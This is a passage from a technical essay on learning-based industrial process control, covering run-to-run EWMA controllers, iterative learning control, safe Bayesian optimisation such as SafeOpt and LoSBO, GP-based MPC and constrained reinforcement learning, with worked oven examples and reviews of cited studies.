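| 6 | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4 |

At this weight, the true gain can be almost five times the model's before the loop becomes unstable. Fouling changes the oven's gain, b, by a factor of only 2.5, so a run-to-run controller could keep one model of the oven through fouling and cleaning.

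A stable controller can still make the product worse. If the offset only fluctuates at random from run to run, each correction responds to noise that is no longer present. The thickness variance is then 2/(2 − λβ/b) times the noise variance, by a formula that Wang and He also take from Ingolfsson and Sachs. That is 1.25 times with a perfect model and 2.5 times when β/b = 3. If the offset instead drifts by 1 nm a run, the film settles b/(λβ) nm off target, or 2.5 nm with a perfect model. A larger λ reduces this bias but amplifies the noise. In *Stability Analysis of Double Ewma Run-To-Run Control with Metrology Delay*, Good and Qin warn that poor tuning can also make a double EWMA controller, which is popular for steadily drifting processes, unstable.

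A drifting gain is a harder problem. If β keeps growing, λβ/b eventually exceeds 2 whatever the weight, and Wang and He show that the standard controller then fails. The alternative is to hold the offset estimate fixed and update b, which handles a drifting gain but fails when the offset drifts. The engineer therefore has to know which of the two is drifting, and cannot determine this from one thickness measurement per run at a nearly constant deposition time.

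### Late measurements

Factories often measure a wafer several runs after processing it. If each result arrives f runs late, the controller has to use the offset implied by an older run. Leaving out constant terms, Ai and colleagues' equation for the estimate becomes

ĉ(n+1) = (1 − λ)·ĉ(n) + λ·(1 − β/b)·ĉ(n−f)

For λ = 0.4, the upper limit on β/b falls from 5 to 3.5 when measurements arrive one run late, and to about 2.86 when they arrive two runs late. A ratio of 3 cuts the error by 80% a run when measurements are prompt but is unstable when they are two runs late. The thickness then swings up and down in cycles of seven or eight runs. The swings grow by only about 2% a run, so they could be mistaken for ordinary variation for some time.

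If the model is reasonably accurate, with β/b between 0 and 2, no fixed delay can make the estimate grow, because the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to less than 1. Good and Qin derive stability conditions for machines with several inputs and outputs in *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay*.

Real delays also vary, and operators skip some measurements. Ai and colleagues prove stability for random delays with a Lyapunov function that depends on the current delay. Their theorem replaces an earlier one by Ai that they found to be wrong. They also describe work by Zheng and colleagues on machines that process two products. A single estimate for the whole machine became unstable when the process drifted and the model's error differed between the products, while a separate estimate for each product was stable.

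### Iterative learning control

An EWMA controller corrects a few numbers per run. Iterative learning control (ILC) corrects a whole profile, such as the heater power at every minute of a batch. It suits plants that repeat the same task, because the error at each minute of one run shows how to change the commands for the next. The usual update is

u(j+1) = Q·[u(j) + L·e(j)]

where u(j) lists all the commands in run j, e(j) lists the errors (target minus measurement), L is a learning matrix and Q is a filter. Leave out the filter for now, and let P be the matrix that describes how a command at one minute changes the measurements at all later minutes. Changing the commands by L·e(j) changes the measurements by P·L·e(j), so

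e(j+1) = (I − P·L)·e(j)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the run-to-run equation with a matrix in place of 1 − λβ/b. *Modifying and optimizing the inverse of the frequency response circulant matrix* (2021) gives two conditions. The error goes to zero from every starting profile if and only if all eigenvalues of I − P·L have absolute values below 1. The overall size of the error, its Euclidean norm, shrinks in every single run if all the singular values, which measure how much the matrix can stretch a profile, are below 1.

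A design can pass the first test and still fail the second badly. Suppose the clean oven runs hour-long batches from a stored power profile, without feedback, and the rule adds l kilowatts at each minute for every degree of error one minute later. Power cannot affect earlier temperatures, so I − P·L is triangular and its eigenvalues all equal its diagonal entry, 1 − 0.5·l. With l = 1, they are all 0.5 and convergence is certain. But an extra kilowatt held for an hour heats this oven by almost 5 °C, so if the first batch is 1 °C too cold throughout, the second ends about 4 °C too hot, the third 16 °C too cold and the fourth 59 °C too hot. By the seventh batch, the calculated error exceeds 1,000 °C. The first minutes converge, and each later minute would settle once the minutes before it had settled, but no plant could wait that long.

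With l = 0.2 all the singular values are below 1, although the eigenvalues rise to 0.9. After one correction the error is 0.9 °C in the first minute, 0.81 °C in the second, and less than 0.01 °C from the 44th minute on. *Overcoming Output Constraints in Iterative Learning Control Systems by Reference Adaptation* (2020) warns that errors can become arbitrarily large during learning despite asymptotic stability. *Multivariable Iterative Learning Control Design Procedures* (2018), which works with an industrial printer, also treats convergence and good behaviour during learning as separate requirements.

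Engineers rarely know P well at high frequencies, so they usually make Q a low-pass filter, which stops the learning there. *Robust Monotonic Convergent Iterative Learning Control Design* (2020) points out that the error then never quite reaches zero. In the simplest case, where Q multiplies by 0.9 and the unfiltered rule would remove the error in one run, a tenth of the original error remains permanently. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile. *Learning for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) reports measurements over ten repetitions of a task. The first learning rule made the error grow, but a more accurate model and a Q-filter brought it down close to the resolution of the position sensor.

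### Rohrs' example, one run at a time

Adaptive ILC learns the controller's settings instead of its commands. Altın and Barton, in *Rohrs' Example Revisited*, applied it to the plant from Rohrs' counterexample, with the same reference model, starting gains and adaptation gains. Each run lasted five seconds, and after the first run the update rule was

θₖ(t) = θₖ₋₁(t) + γ·ωₖ(t)·eₖ(t)

where k is the run, t is the time within it, and ω contains the command and the measured output. The rule accumulates the same product of signal and error as the live version, but over runs. Without the plant's fast part, theory guarantees that the error goes to zero at every instant. With it, Altın and Barton found:

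| Command | Disturbance | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2 sin 4t | none | Falls for 2 runs, then grows until the simulation breaks down |
| 1 | none | Falls for 3 runs, then grows |
| 0 | constant 1 | Falls for 9 runs, then grows |
| 0.1 | 0.01 sin 8t | Falls for about 25 runs, then grows |
| 0.1 | 0.1 sin 4t | Falls after an initial transient, over 100 runs |

When the command is a constant 1, the ordinary live adaptive controller already performs well. The run-by-run learner also acts to remove the brief lag at the start, which requires fast corrections at frequencies where the model is wrong. These corrections ruin the controller's performance.

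Altın and Barton prove that if the same oscillation appears in the error and in the measured signal in every run, the settings grow in proportion to the number of runs. The proof covers only the update rule, and their evidence for the complete loop comes from simulation. They consider the Q-filter an easy remedy for ordinary ILC but leave the question open for adaptive ILC, because filtering has mostly proved ineffective or even harmful in live adaptive control. A plant could stop learning as soon as the error rises and return to its best settings, which is much easier between runs than within one. But the controller that fails after about 25 runs would have passed a 20-run trial.

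### Reinforcement learning for wafer polishing

Chemical mechanical planarization polishes a wafer flat with a rotating pad and an abrasive slurry. The result depends nonlinearly on the recipe, so a linear model fits poorly. *MFRL-BI* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents a model-free RL controller for such processes.

Its basic search tries two recipes, one slightly to each side of the current one along a random direction, and moves towards the one with the lower cost. This search alone performs poorly when the process drifts, so Li and colleagues added Bayesian inference. Before each run, the controller searches for the best recipe assuming the disturbance equals the mean of its current probability distribution. After the run, it updates that distribution using the measured output.

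All the searching happens offline, using virtual metrology (software that predicts what a measurement would show), so no real wafers are used for experiments. This phase fills a database with recipes and disturbances from 1,000 simulated production cycles of 50 runs each. During production, the controller only updates its estimate of the disturbance and looks up the recipe stored for the closest match.

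Li and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated polisher. The recipe sets the downforce, platen speed and slurry concentration, and the objective is to minimize the squared deviations of the removal rate and the within-wafer variation from their targets.

| Controller | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|
| None | 259,890 |
| Regression model with EWMA correction | 64,886 |
| Basic RL | 3,705 |
| Process model of the correct form, without disturbance correction | 247 |
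| RL with Bayesian inference | 116 |
| Theoretical optimum | 93 |

The Bayesian step cuts the cost of basic RL by 97%. However, the optimum in the last row comes from an EWMA controller with the right model and weight, so RL has no advantage when a factory's process is already well understood. The simulation also favors the method, which assumes that the process stays the same between the offline phase and production. Li and colleagues prove that the offline search converges to the best recipe under assumptions about its noise. They do not prove that the production loop of estimating and looking up is stable, and they leave limits on the recipe to future work.

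### Handing control from an old rule to a learner

In *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) let the learner act directly on the process, supervised by an older rule. Their plant is a simulated reactor that turns substance A into product B, which can react further into an unwanted by-product. The reactions release heat, and the controller sets the flow of cooling water, between 0 and 10 litres a second, 40 times in a one-hour batch. The temperature should stay between 298 and 378 K.

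The old rule is an iterative learning controller with two layers. One revises the plan after each batch, and the other revises the rest of the plan at every step within the batch. Both use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements. The learner is a neural network. In pre-training it never touches the plant, and its reward is higher the closer its commands are to those of the old rule. Then the two share control:

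u = θ·u_old + (1 − θ)·u_new

θ = [1 − exp(−1.1·|u_new − u_old|)]·(K − k)/K

where k is the number of batches so far and K is 1,000. The first factor gives the old rule more weight when the two disagree. The second lowers that weight steadily to zero.

The old rule's influence shrinks on a fixed schedule, whether or not the learner has improved. Suppose the old rule's output is 8 litres a second and the learner's, wrongly, is 2. If these outputs stay the same, the reactor gets almost exactly 8 litres a second at the start, 5.0 after 500 batches, 2.6 after 900, and 2 after 1,000.

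Lin and colleagues call this phase "safety-guaranteed", but they give no theorem that covers the blended command or the learner on its own. A proof for the old rule does not apply to a network that imitates it approximately and then continues to train. Blending two stabilising controllers also does not always give a stabilising one. The paper's optimisation problems include the model's equations but not the 378 K limit.

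The remaining evidence comes from one simulated reactor, with cooling water 5 K colder than planned and random disturbances. In that simulation, the combined method followed the reference more closely than plain RL from the first batch, and plain RL never overtook it. Lin and colleagues do not report how often either method broke the temperature limit, so the result is an observation about tracking accuracy more than safety.

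A hard cap on the disagreement would have been easier to defend. In the clean oven with K = 1 kW/°C, a learner that can change the heater command by at most 1 kW acts like an extra disturbance of at most 0.5 °C a minute, so the ultimate bound rises from 5 °C to 3.5/0.6, or about 5.8 °C, whatever the learner does.

### Faults within a run

Learning between runs requires runs that end and resemble each other. A furnace that operates continuously for months has no natural break in which to update its controller. When runs do end, a one-off event causes the controller to adjust later runs wrongly. If a single film comes out 10 nm too thick for a reason that never recurs, an EWMA controller with λ = 0.4 and a perfect model makes the next film 4 nm too thin and the one after that 2.4 nm too thin.

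Learning between runs also cannot respond to a fault during the batch in which it occurs. If a heating element fails ten minutes into an hour-long batch, the recipe stays the same for the remaining fifty minutes, and the correction reaches the next batch at the earliest. If measurements arrive two runs late, two more batches run on the old recipe before the correction. Until then, only the ordinary feedback loop, the operators and the interlocks can respond to the fault.

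## The case for learning within measured error bounds

A controller can respond to a fault in the current batch only if it learns while the product is still in the oven. Engineers who take the third position accept such learning only if they have a limit on how wrong the learned model can be, and the controller gives only commands that are safe for every model within that limit.

The clean oven shows how this differs from ordinary adaptation. While K = 1, its records also fit the false model with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, whose best gain makes the real oven unstable. An algorithm that keeps both the true and the false model accepts only gains at which both are stable, so it rejects every gain of 3.8 or more. It doesn't need to determine which model is right, but the true plant has to be among the models it keeps.

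### Gaussian processes

The usual tool for this is Gaussian process (GP) regression, which turns measurements into a curve with a band around it. The band is narrow near the measurements and wide elsewhere.

One cause of the oven's disturbances is cold product. Let g(m) be the temperature change per minute that a load of m tonnes causes and that the oven's one-line model leaves out. Before taking any measurements, the engineer chooses an expected value for g, usually zero, and a kernel, a function that sets how closely g at one load is related to g at another. A common kernel is

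c(m, m′) = s²·exp(−(m − m′)²/(2ℓ²))

where s is the typical size of g, and the length scale ℓ is roughly how far the load has to change before g changes noticeably. Given a list y of measurements, the GP has the mean and variance

μ(m) = c(m)ᵀ(C + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(m) = s² − c(m)ᵀ(C + σₙ²I)⁻¹c(m)

Here C holds the kernel values between the measured loads, c(m) holds those between the measured loads and m, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The confidence band is μ ± βσ, and the choice of β is the main weakness of the approach.

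Let s = 2 °C, ℓ = 1 tonne and σₙ = 0.5 °C, and suppose that the only measurement so far is −1.7 °C for a one-tonne load. With β = 2, the GP gives:

| Load, tonnes | Mean, °C per minute | Standard deviation | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 0.49 | −2.6 to −0.6 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.62 | −4.2 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.00 | −4.0 to 4.0 |

At four tonnes, the GP has learned almost nothing and returns the engineer's initial guess. The band also depends on s and ℓ, which engineers often estimate from the same data. A reliable band matters most when there are few measurements, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) warns that estimates of s and ℓ can be poor then.

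### Planning with a margin for model error

MPC can turn the band into a safety margin, a technique called constraint tightening. The controller plans a temperature path using the GP's mean and corrects any deviation from the path with K = 1. On the clean oven, the deviation e then obeys

e(k+1) = 0.4·e(k) + r(k)

where r is the part of g that the mean got wrong. (For simplicity, this ignores every other disturbance and the effect of sensor noise on the feedback.) If r never exceeds w, the deviation is at most w after one minute, 1.4w after two and 1.56w after three, and it never exceeds w/0.6. The optimiser therefore plans as if the limit were 208 − w one minute ahead, 208 − 1.4w two minutes ahead, and so on down to 208 − w/0.6.

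For a one-tonne load, w is 0.97 °C and the planned temperature may reach 206.4 °C. The ceiling is 202.6 °C for two tonnes and 201.3 °C for four. After ten two-tonne loads, the band at two tonnes shrinks to about ±0.3 °C and the ceiling rises to about 207.5 °C. The controller can plan higher temperatures as data come in, but only for loads similar to those it has already handled.

The plan must also end in an invariant set where a fallback controller can keep the oven within its limits indefinitely. Otherwise the controller could steer the oven into a state from which no safe plan exists. (A predictive safety filter uses the same kind of plan to check another controller's commands.)

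Schoellig and colleagues distinguish two versions of this scheme. Robust MPC respects the limits for every model in the band, while chance-constrained MPC allows a small, chosen probability of violating them. Both need a band that contains the real plant. For Bayesian linear regression, a simpler relative of the GP, Schoellig and colleagues warn that the error bounds become overconfident if the engineer chooses the wrong basis functions.

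GPs are also slow on large data sets because computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For a chemical reactor with long records, engineers may prefer a recurrent neural network, whose internal memory lets it represent slow effects. An ordinary recurrent network does not provide an error band. Lyapunov-based MPC, which Panagiotis Christofides and colleagues developed for chemical processes, instead relies on a separate limit ν on the model's prediction error. It also requires the first command of every plan to reduce V at least as much as a trusted control law would.

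In this example, K = 1 is the trusted law for the clean oven and ν is 1 °C a minute. If the oven is 6 °C too hot, the network may predict an error of 2.4 °C one minute later. The true error is then at most 3.4 °C, so V = x² falls from 36 to at most 11.6. By the same argument, V falls whenever the error exceeds 1.7 °C, so the ultimate bound is 1.7 °C.

When the plant changes, engineers can retrain the network on recent data, for example whenever its prediction errors pass a threshold. If this halves ν, it also halves the ultimate bound. But the retrained network is a new function, and its ν has to hold everywhere the plant may go, including conditions missing from the recent data. Tests on recorded data only sample the conditions the plant may meet. Schoellig and colleagues mention the stricter option of deriving error bounds from limits on how fast the network's output can change with its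 input. The engineer then has to know a similar limit for the plant.

### How a certified region grows with data

A learned model may be accurate near the operating point and inaccurate farther away. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) showed how to find the region where a controller is certain to be stable, and how to enlarge that region safely.

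The method starts with a rough model, a Gaussian process (GP) for the model's errors, a function V, and a policy that is stable in a small region. At every point on a grid of states, it calculates the highest value V could reach one step later under any model within the GP's error bounds. If that value is below the current V by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points, V falls there whichever of those models matches the true plant. The certified region is the largest set of the form V ≤ c in which every grid point passes this test.

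To enlarge the region, the algorithm selects the combination of state and command with the widest band from those that are certain to keep the plant inside the region. It drives the plant there and records what happens. The new measurement narrows the band, so points just outside the old boundary may now pass the test. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the region as large as possible and repeats the process.

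Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a chosen high probability, the certified region always lies inside the truly stable one and no experiment leaves it. They also proved that, after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has explored at least as much as an idealised learner given near-exact next values of V within the safe set.

The safety theorem holds for the practical version of the algorithm, but the exploration result holds only for an idealised version that no computer can run efficiently. The only test was on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright by a motor too weak to lift it once it leans too far. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

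In that test, however, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the value required by the proof was too conservative. With β at 2, the condition on V holds with high probability at each state individually, but not jointly across all states. A precursor, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), used the same value on a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller.

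The grid is the other obstacle, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A pendulum has two state variables, while a distillation column can have dozens. The work matters historically because it joined learning, exploration and a stability proof in one algorithm, but it provides little evidence about whether a process plant could use the algorithm.

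### SafeOpt

Many engineers would be content to tune a few settings of an ordinary controller on the machine. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a Gaussian process to the controller's performance as a function of its settings, then using that model to pick the next settings to try. It may need only tens of trials. The ordinary version sometimes tries bad settings, so Sui and colleagues introduced a safe version, SafeOpt, in 2015.

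The engineer supplies a threshold h that performance must never fall below, some settings already known to be safe, and a slope limit L (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant), which is the most that performance can change per unit of distance between settings. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the steps:

1. Fit the GP to all trials so far. For each setting, keep the tightest lower and upper limits on performance that any round has produced.
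2. Extend the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if, for some x already in the set, the lower limit at x minus L·|x − x′| is at least h.
3. Mark the possible maximisers, which are the safe settings whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit.
4. Mark the possible expanders. These are safe settings where a good result could bring new settings into the safe set.
5. Among all marked settings, run the one with the widest band, measure the performance and go back to step 1.

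Let h = 6 and L = 2, and suppose the band at the current setting runs from 9 to 10.5. Every setting within (9 − 6)/2 = 1.5 units of it is then safe. If the true performance is 10.5, the safe distance is 2.25 units, so the current setting is an expander, meaning that measuring there again could enlarge the safe set.

If the band and L are right, SafeOpt avoids all unsafe settings with a chosen high probability and comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. The original algorithm needs a grid of candidate settings, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical for tuning more than about three parameters at once.

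The proof also treats f as fixed, and SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set. If SafeOpt added K = 4 to the set while the oven was fouled, it would still list that setting as safe after a cleaning made it unstable. Researchers have developed versions for changing plants, but Stenger and colleagues found only two hardware studies that used one.

### The proved band and the band in use

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm that engineers cannot bound. Nearly everyone who implements these algorithms also replaces the proved value of β with a constant, so the theorem no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues list published examples that use 2, 3 and 4.

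A proved value is

β = B + (R/σₙ)·√(ln det(I + C/σₙ²) + 2·ln(1/δ))

where δ is the accepted probability of failure, R describes the size of the noise (for normally distributed noise, its standard deviation), and B is an upper limit on a particular norm of the unknown function. The norm measures how large and how rough the function is, relative to the chosen kernel.

For the oven with its single measurement and δ = 1%, β is B + 3.5. Even if B is only 1, the band is more than twice as wide as with β = 2. The controller would then have to keep a two-tonne load below 196 °C, so it could not run the oven at 200 °C. This restriction helps explain why engineers choose β = 2.

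To test whether the constant causes real harm, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets and drew the band with β = 2. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. This number varied greatly between functions, and the check included regions without any data, where SafeOpt might never sample.

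They therefore also ran the optimisation itself, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each of 100 functions. A run counts as unsafe if any of its trials falls below the threshold. The last column shows where the final setting lies on a scale from the threshold (0%) to the true optimum (100%).

| SafeOpt with | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
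|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The worst function, with 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, is an extreme case, and a real machine may respond more smoothly than these random curves. The average of 4% is more representative, but it is still high if one bad trial can ruin a reactor. There were no violations with the correct B, which suggests that the theory is sound and that the violations came from using the wrong value of B.

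But an engineer has no way to find the correct B. Mathematicians have several exact expressions for the norm, but all of them require knowing the function, which the engineer doesn't. Numerical methods based on these expressions generally give lower bounds, and safety needs an upper bound. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic, non-trivial case in which anyone has derived B from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because doubling B left more than two thirds of the runs unable to start. The engineer can't find a good value by experiment either, because the limits apply from the first trial.

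The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a length scale four times too long, violations occurred again even with the right norm. Stenger and colleagues mention a hardware study on an autonomous racing car that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen GP parameters.

SafeOpt shares this problem with the exploration theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues and with any MPC scheme that takes its margins from this formula, because they all contain the same kind of norm bound. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a different kind of uncertainty bound in a SafeOpt-style algorithm and proves that each trial is safe with high probability. The proof still depends on assumptions about the unknown functions, so an engineer would have to check those instead.

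### A slope limit instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is to take the GP out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), needs the slope limit L, which SafeOpt already uses, and a limit E on the measurement error. After a trial at x with measured performance y, a setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

The proof combines two limits. The measurement y at x is off by at most E, so the true performance there is at least y − E. Performance can fall by at most L·|x − x′| between x and x′, so at x′ it is at least y − E − L·|x − x′|. If both limits are right, this bound is certain, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee is only probabilistic.

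Suppose the measured performance is 10, the noise is at most 0.5, the threshold is 6 and the slope limit is 2. The true performance is at least 9.5, so it can fall by 3.5 before it reaches the threshold. Every setting within 3.5/2 = 1.75 units of the measured one is therefore safe.

If the true slope limit is 4, the safe distance is only 3.5/4 = 0.875. LoSBO would still classify a setting 1.75 units away as safe, though performance there could be as low as 9.5 − 4 × 1.75 = 2.5. More trials may not reveal the mistake in time, because the trial that reveals the steeper slope may also cause the damage. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from the tuning trials and suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. Stenger and colleagues also suggest a sensitivity analysis, but caution that finding L is not trivial.

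A finite slope limit L may not exist. In the clean oven, with disturbances of up to 3 °C a minute, the ultimate bound is 7.5 °C at K = 3, 30 °C at K = 3.6 and infinite at K = 3.8. If performance depends on this bound, no slope limit is valid all the way to 3.8, so the engineer has to exclude the dangerous gains before the search begins. That requires much of the knowledge the search was supposed to provide. Still, unlike the norm, a slope is something a process engineer can discuss and check.

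Noise can also cause false alarms. A setting with a true performance of 6 is safe, but it may be measured at 5.5 and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to prevent this, which in the example shrinks the approved distance from 1.75 to 1.5 units.

In the tests with 100 random functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. It also reached 90.9% of the possible improvement, more than any version of SafeOpt in the table. It can do this because β now affects only the choice of the next trial, so a band that is too narrow can speed up the search without endangering the plant. But the comparison favors LoSBO, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions and added 10%. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting, and they suspect that it would fail to explore properly in some unusual cases. A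 variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid and so can handle more settings.

### Injection moulding and other industrial evidence

An injection-moulding machine pushes molten plastic into a mould and repeats the same cycle for every part. The pressure inside the mould strongly affects part quality and behaves differently from mould to mould, so automatic tuning during production would be useful. *Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding* (Ahlers, Göllinger and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to test a cautious method for such tuning.

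The method first predicts a penalty score for new controller settings with a neural model of the machine, which it retrains after each cycle on the last four cycles. The score combines pressure error with abrupt changes in the drive command. A Gaussian process then corrects for the difference between predicted and measured scores. The algorithm searches only within a box around the best settings so far and picks the settings with the lowest pessimistic score, which is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The box grows by 10% after a success and shrinks by 10% after a failure. The calculation took 9.4 seconds on average for the largest controller, and it can run while the part cools.

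Ahlers and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on three controllers: a proportional controller with one parameter, a proportional-integral controller with six, and a nonlinear controller with 30. Each comparison consisted of 50 runs of 20 iterations, and every run began with the same simple proportional controller.

The study measured risk by the highest cost in a run and by the sum of all increases in cost from one cycle to the next, but did not count unsafe or worsened cycles. With the cautious method, the initial controller had the highest cost, and performance first got worse at the fifth iteration, when the search was already close to its final settings. The sum of increases was substantially greater for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which found nothing better than the starting point within 20 iterations for the 30-parameter controller. The cautious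 method matched or beat the best cost of ordinary Bayesian optimisation on all three controllers.

The method does not guarantee this behaviour. It has no safe set or proven band, and its pessimistic cost function relies on the GP's estimate of its own uncertainty. The test is more realistic because the simulated machine follows different equations from the neural model, but Ahlers and colleagues assumed they knew the points at which the filling behaviour changes. They plan tests on real machines.

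Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller or robot directly on the equipment. Their authors include Menn and Trimpe, who criticised SafeOpt's bounds, and Schoellig, who worked on the pendulum algorithm. The reviewers classed 26 of the studies as laboratory demonstrators and 11 as industrial or process control. Sixteen studies used safe exploration, while 57 used ordinary Bayesian optimisation without extensions.

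Only five studies appear in both the industrial and safe groups. They concern a free-electron laser, two precision motion systems, an electric motor, and the control of current and voltage. None involves a reactor, a furnace or a distillation column. The Lipschitz-only approach has also been used on hardware to tune a car's steering controller.

Most of the safe applications fix β and the GP's parameters in advance. Stenger and colleagues accept that this can still produce usefully cautious behaviour, but say it is not always clear how to choose those parameters when the function is truly unknown. They see an important next step in showing, on something beyond a laboratory demonstrator, how an engineer can determine them before tuning begins.

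## The case for building stability into reinforcement learning

Safe Bayesian optimisation can tune a few settings, but a reinforcement-learning policy is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, too many to explore one safe step at a time. Those who take the fourth position therefore restrict the learning so that every policy it can produce has a proof of stability.

Ordinary model-free RL does not guarantee stability, even for very small controllers. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, had an RL algorithm tune only the two gains of a proportional-integral controller on a simulated plant. The algorithm earned a point for each step on which the error was within a small tolerance. In ten runs, it often made the loop unstable and struggled to recover. Lawrence and colleagues note that stability during learning depends on the reward,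 how heavily the algorithm discounts future rewards, and many other settings that engineers pick by trial and error.

### Limits on average cost

Constrained RL adds a second score. Besides the reward, the algorithm counts a cost, such as the number of minutes a batch spends above 208 °C, and it looks for the policy with

the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A common method trains the policy to maximize reward − λ·cost and raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit d. The policy therefore meets this limit, at best, only once training has converged, and may exceed it many times before then.

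Even then, a limit on the average is weak. If the limit is d = 0.1 violations per batch, a policy can meet it with one violation in every tenth batch, or with 99 perfect batches and ten violations in the hundredth. The two may be about equally bad if a violation only overcooks the product slightly, but in a reactor, ten violations in a row could mean a runaway reaction.

An engineer can lower d, but then has to show that the policy meets it. If N independent batches in a row have no violations, the true share of batches with violations is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 batches without a violation, and the count restarts after every weight update.

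*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how well penalties work in a chemical process. The agent sets the coolant temperature for a simulated reactor that releases heat and has to stay between 345 and 355 K. The baseline agent received 10,000 points for every step within the limits and −1,000 for every step outside, which is roughly constrained RL with a fixed λ. After 10,000 training episodes of 200 steps, it failed in 34.30% of the test episodes, meaning that the reactor reached a state from which no coolant temperature could keep it within the limits for good. With five times as much training, it still failed in 14.58%.

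A limit on the controller's commands is easier to enforce than a limit on the plant's behavior, because the controller chooses the commands. *Reinforcement Learning Process Control in Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing* (Vagenas, 2025) studies metal 3D printing, in which a laser or electron beam melts powder layer by layer. In one of its methods, the last layer of the policy network keeps each new laser power within a set distance of the previous one, 0.2 W or 1 W in the tests. This limit holds for any network weights, so no update can break it, during training or afterwards. But it restricts only how fast the power changes, so the metal can still get too hot.

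### Rewarding a falling V

Vernade and colleagues show why solving the optimal control problem for a linear plant with quadratic costs also gives a Lyapunov function. This function is J(x), the total future cost from state x under the best policy. After each step, that step's cost is no longer part of the future total, so J falls by exactly that amount.

RL algorithms usually multiply future costs by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. J then obeys

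J(next state) − J(state) = (1 − γ)·J(next state) − cost of the step

With γ = 0.99, J rises from one state to the next whenever the cost of that step is less than 1% of J at the next state. J may still be a Lyapunov function, but this needs to be checked. An RL algorithm also has only a neural network's estimate of J, which may be wrong.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025) try to train that estimate of future reward to behave as a Lyapunov function. Their candidate, L, is the negative of the estimate, and training adds one penalty if L is negative and another if L rises. They tested the penalties with four standard RL algorithms on a simulated reactor, with coolant between 250 and 350 K, and compared the results with those of an MPC controller that knew the reactor's equations exactly.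 In 20 test episodes with sensor noise of up to 0.5%, the penalties reduced overshoot and temperature swings after a setpoint change.

That is evidence of better control but not of stability, because a penalty only discourages L from rising, and the method doesn't check whether L falls at every state. For three of the four algorithms, the penalty on a rising L also compares the current estimate of L with the one from the previous training update, for the same recorded states and commands. It therefore discourages L from rising between two versions of the network, whereas Lyapunov's condition is about how L changes from one moment to the next in the reactor. In the printed formula for the fourth algorithm, both penalties have the opposite signs to those in the description.

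Vagenas and George Panoutsos directly tested a stability term in the reward in a study of how deep a laser melts the powder. The term brought no statistically significant improvement. "Stability" in this work means that training runs vary less, which is useful but provides little evidence about the stability of the closed loop.

A later method by Vagenas trains a separate network to predict a stability cost, the squared deviation of the melt pool's area from its target. The policy update then gives this cost a weight that adjusts itself between 0.1 and 0.5. In simulation, the controller set the laser power for each layer of a 35-layer wall to hold the average layer temperature at 2,308 K. Vagenas trained ten agents of each kind and also looked at their policies partway through training:

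| Share of training completed | Mean error, standard algorithm | Mean error, with stability network |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.57 K | 1.87 K |
| Two thirds | 1.74 K | 1.22 K |

After full training, both kinds of agent reached about the same reward. The stability network seems to help the agent learn a good policy sooner, which matters when computing time is limited. The errors are small for both, and no proof covers either agent.

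### Checking a neural certificate

To turn a trained V into a certificate, a program has to show that V falls at every state in a region, including all those that training never visited. The clean oven with a very small neural network shows what this involves. Let the policy be

u = −x − 4·max(0, x − 6)

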